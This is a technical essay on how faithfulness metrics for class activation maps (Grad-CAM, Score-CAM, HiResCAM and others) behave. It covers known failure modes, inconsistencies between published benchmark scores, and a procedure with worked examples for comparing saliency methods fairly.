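Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) compared 14 metrics, six of which measure faithfulness, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. They scored nine real methods, including Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and RISE, and three dummy maps: a random map, the output of an edge detector and a bright blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photos with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 photos with another ResNet-50.

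None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummies low. Pixel Flipping (another name for the deletion test) and Selectivity (which removes patches instead of pixels) both gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50. Another metric, which checks whether the class probability rises as more important pixels are added, ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

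Stassin and colleagues expected a reliable metric to rank all three dummies low, which is too strict for the central blob and the edge map. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a central blob may cover much of what the network used, and edges often carry real evidence too. A moderate rank for either is not a serious failure, but a reliable metric should still rank the random map low.

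They also replaced removed pixels with black, white, random or uniform values and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was always above 0.85 for Selectivity but sometimes below 0.2 for Pixel Flipping. Twelve maps form 66 pairs, and a tau of 0.2 means that about 26 of those pairs swap order when the replacement values change. Selectivity's rankings were far more stable, but they were still wrong on ResNet-50, where Selectivity favoured the random map.

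Gevaert and colleagues found that deletion scores were much less sensitive to the replacement. On ImageNet, scores using the mean colour correlated at 0.87 with scores using blurring and at 0.85 with scores using random colours. The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different correlations. Gevaert and colleagues correlated scores across images for one method at a time, so a high value means that the same images score well under both replacements. Stassin and colleagues correlated average scores across methods. Changing the colour can leave the ranking of images almost intact and still change which method ranks first. Gevaert and colleagues also removed at most 15% of the pixels, which limits how much the replacement colour can affect the result.

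## How the maps fail

A metric averaged over thousands of images doesn't show what is wrong with a single map. Most of the known failures come from a specific part of the method, such as the single weight per channel, the coarse grid or the ReLU. Many of these failures can be detected with a few extra runs of the network.

### Highlighting what the network cannot see

Because a CAM has only one weight per channel, it can highlight a region that the later layers ignore. For example, a toy network might have a single 2-by-2 feature map and a linear layer with a separate weight for each cell, where the weights for the bottom row are zero. If a photo has one dog at top left and another at bottom left, and the feature map responds to both, the CAM highlights both dogs even though the bottom one doesn't affect the network's output.

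| Cell | Response | Weight in the linear layer | Contribution to the logit | CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM averages the gradients 2, 2, 0 and 0 and gets a channel weight of 1. Ablation-CAM also gets 1, because switching off the feature map lowers the logit from 8 to 0. With only one channel, any positive weight produces the same scaled map, so Score-CAM and Opti-CAM produce it too. All four methods show the second dog at 75% brightness, although the logit doesn't depend on that dog.

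Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a realistic network with this property. They removed the last pooling step from VGG16, leaving final feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. They then set all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the next layer to zero, and kept them there while training the network on ImageNet. Cells in the top five rows also respond to pixels below their own squares, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24%, cannot affect the output. The network ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the zeroed weights.

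The test uses two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the unseen strip. STACK-MIX joins two ImageNet photos, and STACK-GEN uses pictures from an image generator. The score, which should be zero, is the norm of the map in the unseen strip (the square root of the sum of its squared values) as a percentage of the norm of the whole map.

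| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Each percentage is the square root of the share of a map's squared brightness that falls in the strip. A map that scores 19.9% has only about 4% of its squared brightness there, while a completely flat map would have 24% and score 49%. Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM therefore make a moderate error on average, and the differences between them are small compared with the standard deviation across images, which is 10 to 13 points. Eigen-CAM, which shows the main pattern in the feature maps and ignores the class, does no better than a flat map.

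Opti-CAM probably does worse than Score-CAM because its objective doesn't penalize brightness in the strip. Pixels there can't change the logit, so the search can leave them bright. Average Drop can't detect the error either, because it uses the same masked image.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer, one linear layer and no access to the lower half of the feature maps. With more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive in the unseen cells wherever the image isn't black. The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment on the trained network, because with random weights the sum before the ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU makes the average positive by removing the negative values.

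A simple way to check a map is to cover a highlighted region and see whether the class logit changes. If it doesn't change at all, the map is probably wrong about that region, unless another part of the image provides the same evidence. For example, if an image shows two dogs and either one is enough for the label, covering one may not change the logit.

### What HiResCAM fixes

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already traced this problem to Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients. HiResCAM skips the averaging:

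M = Σₖ Gₖ ⊙ Aₖ

Gₖ is the grid of gradients for the k-th feature map, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids cell by cell. In the toy network, the top left cell gets 2 × 4 = 8 and the bottom left cell gets 0 × 3 = 0.

HiResCAM's map is exact if the network has a single linear layer after its last feature maps. In that case, the logit is a sum of weights times responses, plus a bias. The gradient of the logit with respect to each response is that response's weight, so HiResCAM displays the terms of the sum. The proof doesn't extend to networks with more layers after the feature maps, such as VGG16, which has three. HiResCAM still scores zero on the altered VGG16 because a cell with no connection to the output always has a gradient of zero. But a saturated feature also has a gradient of zero, so HiResCAM can leave out cells that the network uses.

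HiResCAM's maps also leave out pixels that the network can use. On the altered VGG16, they are blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% cannot affect the output. The 37% in between can affect it through cells higher up, which respond to a large area around their own squares. HiResCAM correctly shows which cells have no effect, but the pixels beneath those cells may still affect the output.

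Draelos and Carin report an average distance of zero between HiResCAM's maps and the locations the network used. They compute those locations with HiResCAM's own formula, so the result follows from the proof and adds nothing to it. Their comparisons with Grad-CAM show more about how the averaging error affects a map's appearance. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps and, for most classes, found Grad-CAM's bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. On one network, Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the annotated objects slightly better, at 31.8% against 29.1%. The error made the maps more plausible in these cases, but it can also make a map less plausible. In two chest scans with lung findings, Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

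### Why average pooling prevents this error

A network with average pooling and one linear layer gives every cell of a feature map the same weight. It can't use a feature in the top half of the grid and ignore it in the bottom half, so a single weight per channel is enough. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map for such a network. ResNets and DenseNets have this design, so the unseen-region problem applies to CAMs from VGG16 but not to those from the last layer of a ResNet.

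A CAM on a ResNet can still be wrong. Score-CAM can give a channel the wrong weight, and the proof covers only the last feature maps. At an earlier layer, later convolutions can treat different positions differently. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau), a shorter version of the study presented at a 2025 conference, repeats the VGG16 results and includes no ResNet test.

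### Coarse grids and enlargement

The altered VGG16 also shows that a cell can respond to pixels as far as 90 rows outside its own square. The five connected rows of cells cover the top 80 pixel rows, but the network can use pixels down to row 170. Enlarging the map adds a smaller error, because smooth enlargement spreads each value half a cell into its neighbour. HiResCAM's maps therefore have nonzero values down to row 88.

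The link between cell and pixel can be even weaker in transformers. Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues found in *CAPE* that every method they displayed on a Swin transformer produced maps that spread widely over photos of birds. They suspect this happens because each patch can take in information from all the others, but they didn't test this. If they're right, a bright cell is a poor guide to where the evidence was in the image.

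Small images make the grid even coarser. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, classified defects on silicon wafers from images of 64 by 64 pixels. The last stage of their Swin transformer had only 2 by 2 cells, so its Grad-CAM map contained four values. On this network and two convolutional ones, Grad-CAM's average deletion areas were between 0.432 and 0.525 (lower is better), while RISE, which doesn't use feature maps, scored about 0.1. The coarse grid is a likely cause of the gap, but Jia and colleagues didn't test its effect separately. They also found that replacing removed pixels with a blurred copy instead of zeros reversed the ranking of the network families, so the figures depend on the replacement too.

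A map from an earlier layer has smaller cells. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) examines a different kind of heatmap, which traces a prediction back to training images, and reports that the highlighted regions stayed on the object in the earlier layers but spread beyond it in the last convolutional layer. If CAMs behave the same way, moving one stage back would give a more precise map, but on a ResNet, Grad-CAM would no longer be exact.

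A safer change is to draw the map as plain blocks, without smoothing. A reader can then see that a 7 by 7 map has 49 values, and won't mistake the curved outline that smoothing produces for the outline of an object.

### Scaling each channel to between 0 and 1

Score-CAM scales every feature map to the same range before using it as a mask. Wang and colleagues chose this over a binary mask to get smoother results. The scaling also makes a channel with a peak response of 0.01 as visible as one with a peak of 10. If the two maps differ only in scale, their masked images are identical and the channels receive the same weight, even though the first hardly responded to the image.

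This does little damage in Score-CAM itself, because the final sum uses the original feature maps. It matters more for methods that add up the scaled maps. *DecomCAM* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) splits the feature maps into ten patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest, and scales each to between 0 and 1. It then adds up the scaled patterns, weighting each by a masking test like Score-CAM's. The weakest pattern therefore starts with the same peak brightness as the strongest, and only the masking test can reduce it.

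Scaling is undefined for a channel that has the same response everywhere, including one that doesn't respond at all. Software can safely skip these channels in Score-CAM. A channel with no response adds nothing to the sum, and one with a uniform response adds the same amount to every cell, which the software removes when it subtracts the minimum of the finished map.

Scaling the finished map also discards information about how much evidence there was. Printing each map's unscaled peak value beside it would let a reader tell strong evidence from weak.

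### Blank maps and missing evidence

Sometimes the weighted sum is negative at every position, and the ReLU turns the whole map black. Chowdhury and colleagues found this for CAM, Grad-CAM and LIFT-CAM on an image of a blood cell from a patient with leukaemia.

A map can be blank even when the prediction depends on the image, because the predicted class can have a negative logit if the other logits are lower. The table gives an invented example for a network with average pooling, one linear layer and no bias.

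| Cell | Evidence for "leukaemia" | Evidence for "healthy" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | −0.5 | −6 | 5.5 |
| Top right | −0.5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Bottom left | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Bottom right | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Mean (logit) | −1 | −3 | 2 |

The network gives "leukaemia" a probability of 0.88, but its map for "leukaemia" is blank. The top left cell decided the outcome by greatly lowering the "healthy" logit. A map of the difference between the two logits shows this. In a two-class network, the probability depends only on that difference, so it is arguably the right thing to map in any case.

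Blank maps can also distort averages. Scaling a blank map to between 0 and 1 divides zero by zero, and software that drops the undefined result from the average will make the method look better than it is. Keeping the map as a black mask penalizes the method heavily, but it includes the failure in the average.

Score-CAM's weighted sum can't be negative, so it would still highlight something in the example above, even though no cell supports "leukaemia" on its own.

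The ReLU also removes evidence against the class from maps that aren't blank. A black cell may have been irrelevant or may have counted strongly against the class, and a reader can't tell which. Leaving out the ReLU and showing negative values in a second colour solves this for CAM, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM. For Score-CAM, this works only if the weights are the changes in score over a baseline image, without the softmax across channels.

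### A map for "cat" that shows the dog

Maps can mark the wrong object when they explain a class other than the predicted one. In the photo discussed earlier, for example, Score-CAM's map for "cat" covered both the dog and the cat. An invented example of how this can happen has two channels, one with a mask that shows only the dog and one with a mask that shows only the cat.

| | Mask showing the dog | Mask showing the cat |
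|---|---|---|
| "Dog" logit | 9 | 4 |
| "Cat" logit | 5 | 6 |
| "Cat" probability | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Weight for "cat" from a softmax over the logits | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Weight for "cat" from a softmax over the probabilities | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Weight for "cat" from the probability divided by the sum | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The dog gets a fairly high "cat" logit because it also has fur, ears and a tail. Its "cat" probability is low because the dog raises the "dog" logit even more. Applying a second softmax to the probabilities removes that difference, so only the original probabilities clearly separate the two animals.

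Whether the map that highlights both animals is wrong depends on whether it is meant to explain the "cat" logit or the "cat" probability. If the dog's fur raises the logit, a faithful map of the logit should include the dog, but a map of the probability should leave it out because the dog makes "cat" less likely. One can test this by covering the dog and recording both values. If the logit doesn't fall, neither map should include the dog.

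Wang and colleagues also show a photo for which VGG16 gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 49.6% and "tiger cat" only 0.2%, and Score-CAM highlighted the right animal for each. So a low probability doesn't always make the map confuse one class with another, but one well-chosen photo can't show how often it does.

Comparing maps for two classes can help explain a mistake, but the comparison is easy to overinterpret. In another example, a network classified a photo labelled "bicycle" as "person". Wang and colleagues compared the two maps and concluded that the network associates bicycles with people because people appear in most of the training photos of bicycles. The maps don't show that, and a simpler explanation is that the photo contains both a person and a bicycle but the label names only one. Covering the person would show whether the network can recognise the bicycle on its own.

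### Noise in the image

A map that changes greatly when someone adds faint noise to the image is hard to trust, especially if the prediction stays the same. Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, measured this for six CAMs, including Ablation-CAM but not Score-CAM. They divided each image into segments, ranked the segments by their average map value, and compared the rankings before and after adding noise, blur, compression or an adversarial attack. Their measure of agreement is rank-biased overlap:

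RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (share of the top d segments common to both rankings)

The sum runs over every depth d, and p is 0.9, so the top of the ranking counts most. Swapping the first two segments lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.9.

Consistency is the median overlap for images whose predicted class stays the same. Responsiveness is how well the overlap distinguishes these images from those whose class changes, measured by AUC. The final score is the product of consistency and responsiveness. Grad-CAM++ did best, and Ablation-CAM was among the worst. For example, on ResNet-50 with compressed ImageNet photos, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.418, Grad-CAM 0.371, HiResCAM 0.343 and Ablation-CAM 0.212.

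There are good reasons to doubt this ranking. A fixed map that ignores the image would have a consistency of 1 and a responsiveness of 0.5, giving it a score of 0.5, which is higher than any score in the study's tables for convolutional networks. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should also have equal scores at the last layer of ResNet-50, because their maps should be identical there, but their scores differ by 0.028. Compression involves no random noise that could explain this gap, so something in the software or the procedure must differ between the two, and it could affect the other methods as well.

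Even a sound measure of stability does not measure faithfulness, because noise can change what the network relies on without changing the top class, and a faithful map should then change too. If the map changes a lot while the logit and the feature maps barely change, the method is the likely cause, so it helps to record the logit along with the map. Comparing maps for several noisy copies of one image shows which highlighted regions are stable.

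### Ablation-CAM on CLIP

CLIP is a model that matches images with text. It has no fixed list of classes, so a CAM for CLIP explains the similarity between the image and a phrase such as "dog". Yang and colleagues compared several methods on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

| Method | Pointing game | Keep score (higher is better) | Remove score (lower is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 82.9 | 47.6 | 12.8 | 0.15 |
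| Score-CAM | 67.3 | 44.5 | 15.1 | 45.3 |
| Ablation-CAM | 48.3 | 37.8 | 17.0 | 45.5 |

The pointing game used photos from VOC 2012, and the keep and remove scores, which measure faithfulness, used ImageNet photos. Ablation-CAM did worst on all three measures. Both perturbation methods did worse than Grad-CAM and took about 300 times as long.

Yang and colleagues suggest that setting feature maps to zero may not suit large pretrained models, but they didn't test this. Another possible cause is redundancy between channels, which FD-CAM was designed to handle. With redundant channels, small accidental effects would determine the weights. CLIP's ResNet-50 also ends in an attention layer instead of average pooling, so one weight per channel is no longer exact. But that affects Grad-CAM too, so it can't by itself explain why Ablation-CAM does so much worse.

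Two experiments would help separate these explanations. Replacing each feature map with its average value instead of zero would test whether zeros are the problem. Switching off groups of similar channels would test for redundancy. Until someone runs these experiments, we can't reliably predict how Ablation-CAM will do on CLIP from its results on ordinary classifiers.

### The parameter-randomisation check

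In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic test for any explanation method. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output back, and makes a new map at each stage. A map that hardly changes can't be showing what the network learned. Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation failed because it produced convincing pictures even from random networks.

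Wang and colleagues report that Score-CAM also passes the randomisation test. Their evidence is a figure in which the maps visibly change as more layers are randomised, but they do not measure how much. A rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation, averaged over many images, would be more informative.

Passing this check is weak evidence that a map is faithful. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note in their extended abstract that Grad-CAM passes, yet it highlights parts of the image that the network can't see. A map with its bright and dark areas reversed would also pass, since it changes whenever the original does. Sarkar and colleagues point out that the check also doesn't test how a map responds to noise in the image.

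For CAMs, randomising the convolutional layers is an especially weak test because it scrambles the feature maps. Even a plain average of them, which uses no information about the class, would look different. A harder test randomises only the layers after the feature maps. This leaves the feature maps unchanged, so the CAM can change only through its channel weights.

Score-CAM might do badly on that version. When it applies a softmax to class probabilities, its weights are nearly equal for a trained network. A random classifier with 1,000 classes will typically give every masked image a similar, low probability, which also makes the weights nearly equal, so the two maps could look much the same. Wang and colleagues found that Score-CAM located the object well even on a VGG16 with 22.0% classification accuracy, although the map was more focused after further training raised the accuracy to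 90.1%. They treat the extra noise in the first map as a sign of a poor classifier. But if the map highlights the object when the network usually gets the class wrong, much of it may come from the feature maps and not from the decision.

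## Running a comparison and reading published ones

A published faithfulness score depends on the network, the images and many small settings as well as on the method, so one method can get very different scores in different papers, as Score-CAM has on VGG16. Tomsett and colleagues found in 2019 that researchers computed faithfulness metrics inconsistently, and that the inconsistencies changed the results.

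### One method, five scores

The table gives Average Drop (lower is better) and Average Increase (higher is better) on VGG16. All the images come from the ImageNet validation set.

| Source | Average Drop, Score-CAM | Average Drop, Grad-CAM | Average Increase, Score-CAM | Average Increase, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 31.5 | 47.8 | 30.6 | 19.6 |
| Poppi and colleagues | 26.1 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 5.9 |
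| Zhang, Torres and colleagues, main results | 13.5 | 14.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |
| Zhang, Torres and colleagues, box study | 12.5 | 15.0 | 42.5 | 40.4 |
| Naidu and colleagues | 66.0 | – | 51.9 | – |

Wang and colleagues drew 2,000 images at random, resized them to 224 by 224 pixels without cropping, and muted half the pixels in each one. Poppi and colleagues used all 50,000 images, cropped them to the centre, and masked them with the whole graded map.

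Chance explains little of the gap between 31.5 and 26.1. If a score lies between 0 and 100 and averages m, its standard deviation across images can't exceed √(m(100 − m)), which is 46.5 for an average of 31.5. With 2,000 random images, the 95% margin of error is therefore at most 1.96 × 46.5/√2000, or about 2 points.

Muting half the pixels could explain why Score-CAM's drop in probability was larger in its own paper, by Wang and colleagues, than in Poppi and colleagues' results. Score-CAM's maps contain few exact zeros, so muting would remove more from them than from other methods' maps. But Grad-CAM's drop was smaller in Wang and colleagues' paper, at 47.8 compared with 66.4 in Poppi and colleagues' results. Muting can't lower the drop unless it also brightens the remaining pixels, and Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether those pixels keep their graded brightness.

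### Using a fixed map to find the difference

Fake-CAM, the map of ones, helps to separate differences in scoring from differences in the maps. It is the same map in every study, so if its score changes, the images, the network's weights or the scoring must differ. On VGG16, Poppi and colleagues report an insertion area of 35.7 for it, while Zhang, Torres and colleagues report 46.1, so the two groups scored insertion differently. Starting from a blurred image would raise the score in this way.

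Subtracting Fake-CAM's score roughly removes that difference. The Score-CAM results are then fairly close, at 11.3 points above Fake-CAM in one study and 16.4 in the other. Grad-CAM is 16.1 points below Fake-CAM in Poppi and colleagues' results but 18.0 points above it in the other study. The starting image can't explain a 34-point gap, so the two groups' Grad-CAM maps were probably different. Naidu and colleagues measured 45.3 for Grad-CAM on this network, compared with 19.6 in Poppi and colleagues' table, which also suggests that the lower figure is the unusual one. Possible causes include taking the gradient of the probability instead of the logit, or taking the feature maps before a ReLU instead of after it.

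The most quoted comparison in the field is between Score-CAM and Grad-CAM on VGG16. Score-CAM leads by 40 points of Average Drop in one paper and by less than one point in another, and much of the larger lead may come from poor Grad-CAM maps.

### A quick arithmetic check

Some published figures can't be right as labelled. An image whose probability rises contributes nothing to Average Drop, and every other image contributes at most 100%. Therefore

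Average Drop ≤ 100 − Average Increase

Naidu and colleagues report an Average Increase of 51.85 for Score-CAM on VGG16, so its Average Drop can't exceed 48.15, but they report 66.03. Their ResNet results have the same problem, with an Average Increase of 53.55 and an Average Drop of 64.23.

Raw logits could produce such values, because a logit can fall below zero and give a drop of more than 100%. The reported average may instead cover only the images whose probability fell. The usual Average Drop would then be 66.03 × 0.4815 = 31.8, close to Wang and colleagues' 31.5. The match may be a coincidence, since the two papers report very different values for Average Increase.

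A reader should compare methods only within one table of one paper, and even there should ask whether each competing method was set up properly. In their 2026 review, Eshghi and colleagues also refuse to rank methods across papers.

### The ranking depends on the network

A result from one network may not hold on another. The table gives ADCC, the combined score of Poppi and colleagues, for six networks.

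| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | Score-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.5 | 75.7 | 81.7 | 28.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.0 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 78.1 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 78.6 | 2.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 75.4 | −0.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 77.6 | 74.6 | 75.6 | −2.0 |

Score-CAM leads on VGG16 and the ResNets, while Grad-CAM leads on the ResNeXts. Testing only VGG16 would be misleading, because Score-CAM's large advantage there does not carry over to ResNeXt-101.

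The penalty for Score-CAM's larger maps decides the result on ResNeXt-101, as it does on ResNeXt-50. Score-CAM still has the better Average Drop (5.4 against 24.1), insertion area (63.6 against 61.0) and deletion area (17.3 against 20.5) on ResNeXt-101, so the reversal doesn't mean that Grad-CAM becomes more faithful on ResNeXts.

Papers can also rank the same methods differently on the same network. On ResNet-50, Poppi and colleagues report a higher insertion area for Score-CAM than for Grad-CAM (54.2 against 48.5), but Zhang, Torres and colleagues report a higher one for Grad-CAM (66.3 against 65.7).

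### An evaluation across methods and metrics

In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) experimented with several explanation methods and metrics. They conclude that existing evaluations don't compare heatmaps fairly or meaningfully, because each metric rests on its own assumptions, which are usually unstated. They also note that the metrics aren't differentiable, which is a drawback when training against them but doesn't affect their use in judging finished maps.

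Opti-CAM's abstract reports that it "largely outperforms other CAM-based approaches" on "the most relevant classification metrics". A later paper by three researchers, two of whom had worked on Opti-CAM, questions which metrics are relevant. Opti-CAM leads when the test keeps the highlighted pixels, but scores below Grad-CAM on insertion.

They also argue that heatmaps don't carry enough information to explain how accurate the network is, how its classes relate to each other or what changing the image would do. A better metric can't fix this. A CAM for one class only scores each location from 0 to 1, so comparing CAMs can at most show which method locates the evidence best.

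### A procedure

1. **State the question.** Decide whether the map should show pixels that are enough for the prediction or pixels that the network needed, and choose the main metric to match. Decide also whether the map explains a logit, a probability or a preference for one class over another. Eshghi and colleagues describe Finer-CAM, which explains the difference between the logits of the target and a similar class. It should not compete with ordinary CAMs on a test that tracks the target's logit alone.

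2. **Fix the network, layer, target class and images before making any maps.** Record the exact weights and the resizing and cropping. If 50,000 images are too many, draw a random sample and publish the file names. Use the predicted class, and report misclassified images separately. Compare all the methods at the same layer, since a change of layer can matter as much as a change of method. Rao and colleagues tested methods at several layers for this purpose. Include one network with average pooling and one linear layer, such as a ResNet, and one without, such as VGG16.

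3. **Add maps that ignore the network.** A flat map shows how much a metric rewards covering the image. A bright blob in the centre shows how much a method could gain from photographers' habit of centring the subject. A random map shows what an uninformative ranking scores, but it should have the same coarse grid and smoothing as the CAMs, because scattered pixels damage an image differently.

4. **Choose three tests.** Use one masking score, such as Average Drop, and give the average brightness of the maps beside it. Use one removal score, insertion for sufficiency or deletion for necessity, with at least two reference images. Then add a test with a known answer, such as the network with an unseen strip, or the synthetic shapes. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* gives a reason not to rely on a single score: deletion ranks Guided Integrated Gradients first, while insertion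 favours Blur Integrated Gradients.

5. **Save the score of every image.** Report the differences between methods on the same images with their intervals, the number of blank or undefined maps, and the time per map with the hardware. Keep failed maps in the averages.

6. **Drop any metric that a method optimises, or report it in a separate table.** For Opti-CAM, this applies to Average Drop, Average Increase and Average Gain. Choose settings such as the number of optimisation rounds on other images than the ones in the test.

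### Paired differences

Some images are easy for every method and others are hard for every method. Comparing two methods image by image removes this shared variation. If sₐ and s_b are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across images, and r is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the difference is

s_d = √(sₐ² + s_b² − 2r sₐ s_b)

Suppose two sets of scores on the same 500 images each have a standard deviation of 0.30, and their correlation is 0.9. The standard deviation of the per-image differences, s_d, is then 0.134, and the 95% margin for the average difference is 1.96 × 0.134/√500 = 0.012. Treating the scores as if they came from different images would give a margin of 0.037. An average difference of 0.02 is larger than the first margin but smaller than the second, so only the paired analysis would detect it.

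Solving the same formula for the number of images gives (1.96 × 0.134/0.005)², or about 2,800, for a margin of 0.005. Many published gaps between CAMs are not much larger than that margin, and few papers report the standard deviation needed to check them.

An ADCC computed from dataset averages has no score per image, so this formula doesn't apply, but a bootstrap can be used instead. Each round draws 500 images with replacement from the original 500 and recomputes both methods' scores and their difference. After a thousand rounds, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

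These intervals account only for the choice of images, not for a different network or another training run of the same network. Five methods form ten pairs, so one or two may appear to differ by luck, and it is safer to name the main comparison in advance. A metric that ranks maps inconsistently is unreliable even if the interval is narrow. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Loercher, 2024) proposes a scheme for checking a metric's reliability with methods from psychological testing, the approach that Tomsett and colleagues introduced to this field.

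### A worked example

Suppose a team wants to know which pixels VGG16 needed, so they use deletion as the main test, with 500 photos. For the known-answer test, they use the altered VGG16 that can't use the bottom strip of the image, and measure the share of each map's norm in that strip. The figures are invented. Lower is better for every measure except brightness, which is neither good nor bad.

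| Map | Average Drop | Average brightness | Deletion, mean colour | Deletion, blurred copy | Unseen strip | Blank maps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.3 | 1.00 | – | – | 49 | 0 | – |
| Random, coarse grid | 55 | 0.50 | 0.290 | 0.360 | 49 | 0 | – |
| Central blob | 40 | 0.25 | 0.190 | 0.260 | 12 | 0 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 30 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.181 | 23 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Score-CAM | 18 | 0.35 | 0.118 | 0.190 | 20 | 0 | 2.5 |
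| Opti-CAM | 2 (optimised) | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.214 | 33 | 0 | 3.0 |

The flat map has no deletion score because it doesn't rank the pixels. Subtracting Grad-CAM's score from Score-CAM's on each image gives these average differences.

| Test | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average Drop | −12 | −15 to −9 |
| Deletion, mean colour | −0.007 | −0.012 to −0.002 |
| Deletion, blurred copy | +0.009 | +0.003 to +0.015 |
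| Unseen strip | −3 | −7 to +1 |

On deletion, all three methods beat the random map and the central blob with both reference images, so their rankings reflect something about the network, or at least about the individual photo. However, with the mean colour as reference, the blob achieves about 60% of Score-CAM's improvement over the random map, even though it is the same for every photo.

Score-CAM beats Grad-CAM when the removed pixels are replaced with the mean colour, but loses when they are replaced with a blurred copy of the image. The intervals for both differences exclude zero, so testing more images wouldn't resolve the conflict. The team can't claim that either method is better at finding the pixels the classifier needs. Averaging each method's deletion scores across the two replacements would give 0.154 and 0.153, which would hide the disagreement.

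Score-CAM scores better than Grad-CAM on Average Drop, but the flat map scores better than both. Score-CAM's maps are also nearly twice as bright as Grad-CAM's, which may explain its lead. The team can test this by showing the top 30% of pixels in each map at full strength and hiding the rest. If the drops are then 23% and 24%, with an interval of −3 to +1 for the difference, most of the 12-point lead came from brightness.

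Opti-CAM's drop of 2% belongs in a separate table. Its deletion scores are worse than the other two methods' with either reference, so it is the weakest of the three at ranking the pixels this network's prediction depends on. It may still be useful for finding a region that preserves the prediction, though that region is large, since the map's average brightness is 0.60.

The known-answer test also needs controls. The central blob scores lowest in the unseen strip because it rarely reaches the bottom of the image. A low score rules out one kind of error but can't establish faithfulness by itself. All three real methods highlight part of the strip, so the team should warn readers about that error whichever method they choose.

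These results apply only to this VGG16 and these photos. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both ranked the needed pixels better than simple controls did, but neither consistently beat the other, and Score-CAM took about 80 times as long. A team with these results would have good reason to use Grad-CAM, as long as it also reports the four blank maps.

### A plant-disease study with a control

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) included a random control in *AgroVisNet*, and it changes the meaning of their results. They trained a small network to recognise 12 healthy and diseased conditions of radish, potato and pointed gourd in 12,432 photos from Bangladesh. It classified 99.52% of the test images correctly. They then scored two kinds of map on 200 test images, using a blurred copy as the reference, and scored a random order on 50 images as the control.

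| Order of pixels | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.932 | 0.356 | 41.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.925 | 0.340 | 61.6 |
| Random | 0.902 | 0.225 | – |

Grad-CAM's insertion area of 0.932 is high, but random order already reaches 0.902 (last row). The maps could therefore improve on random order by at most 0.098, and Grad-CAM improved on it by 0.030. One likely reason random order scores so high is that a blurred leaf still shows the disease. In a separate test, the network kept more than 90% accuracy at all but the strongest of five levels of blur.

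Grad-CAM's lead is also uncertain. The table gives no confidence intervals, and the control was scored on only 50 images, compared with 200 for the maps. If scores varied across images with a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the mean of 200 images and the mean of 50 others would be about 0.031, slightly more than the lead. Scoring the control on the same 200 images would have taken little extra work and allowed a paired comparison. Mandal and colleagues were more careful with classification accuracy, which they compared over five training runs with a correction for multiple tests.

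On deletion, random order scores much better than both maps. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the frame, so removing one compact region leaves plenty of diseased tissue visible. That is plausible, but deleting scattered random pixels would also damage texture across the whole leaf, which would lower the deletion area whether or not the evidence was widespread. Testing a random map on a coarse grid would distinguish the two explanations.

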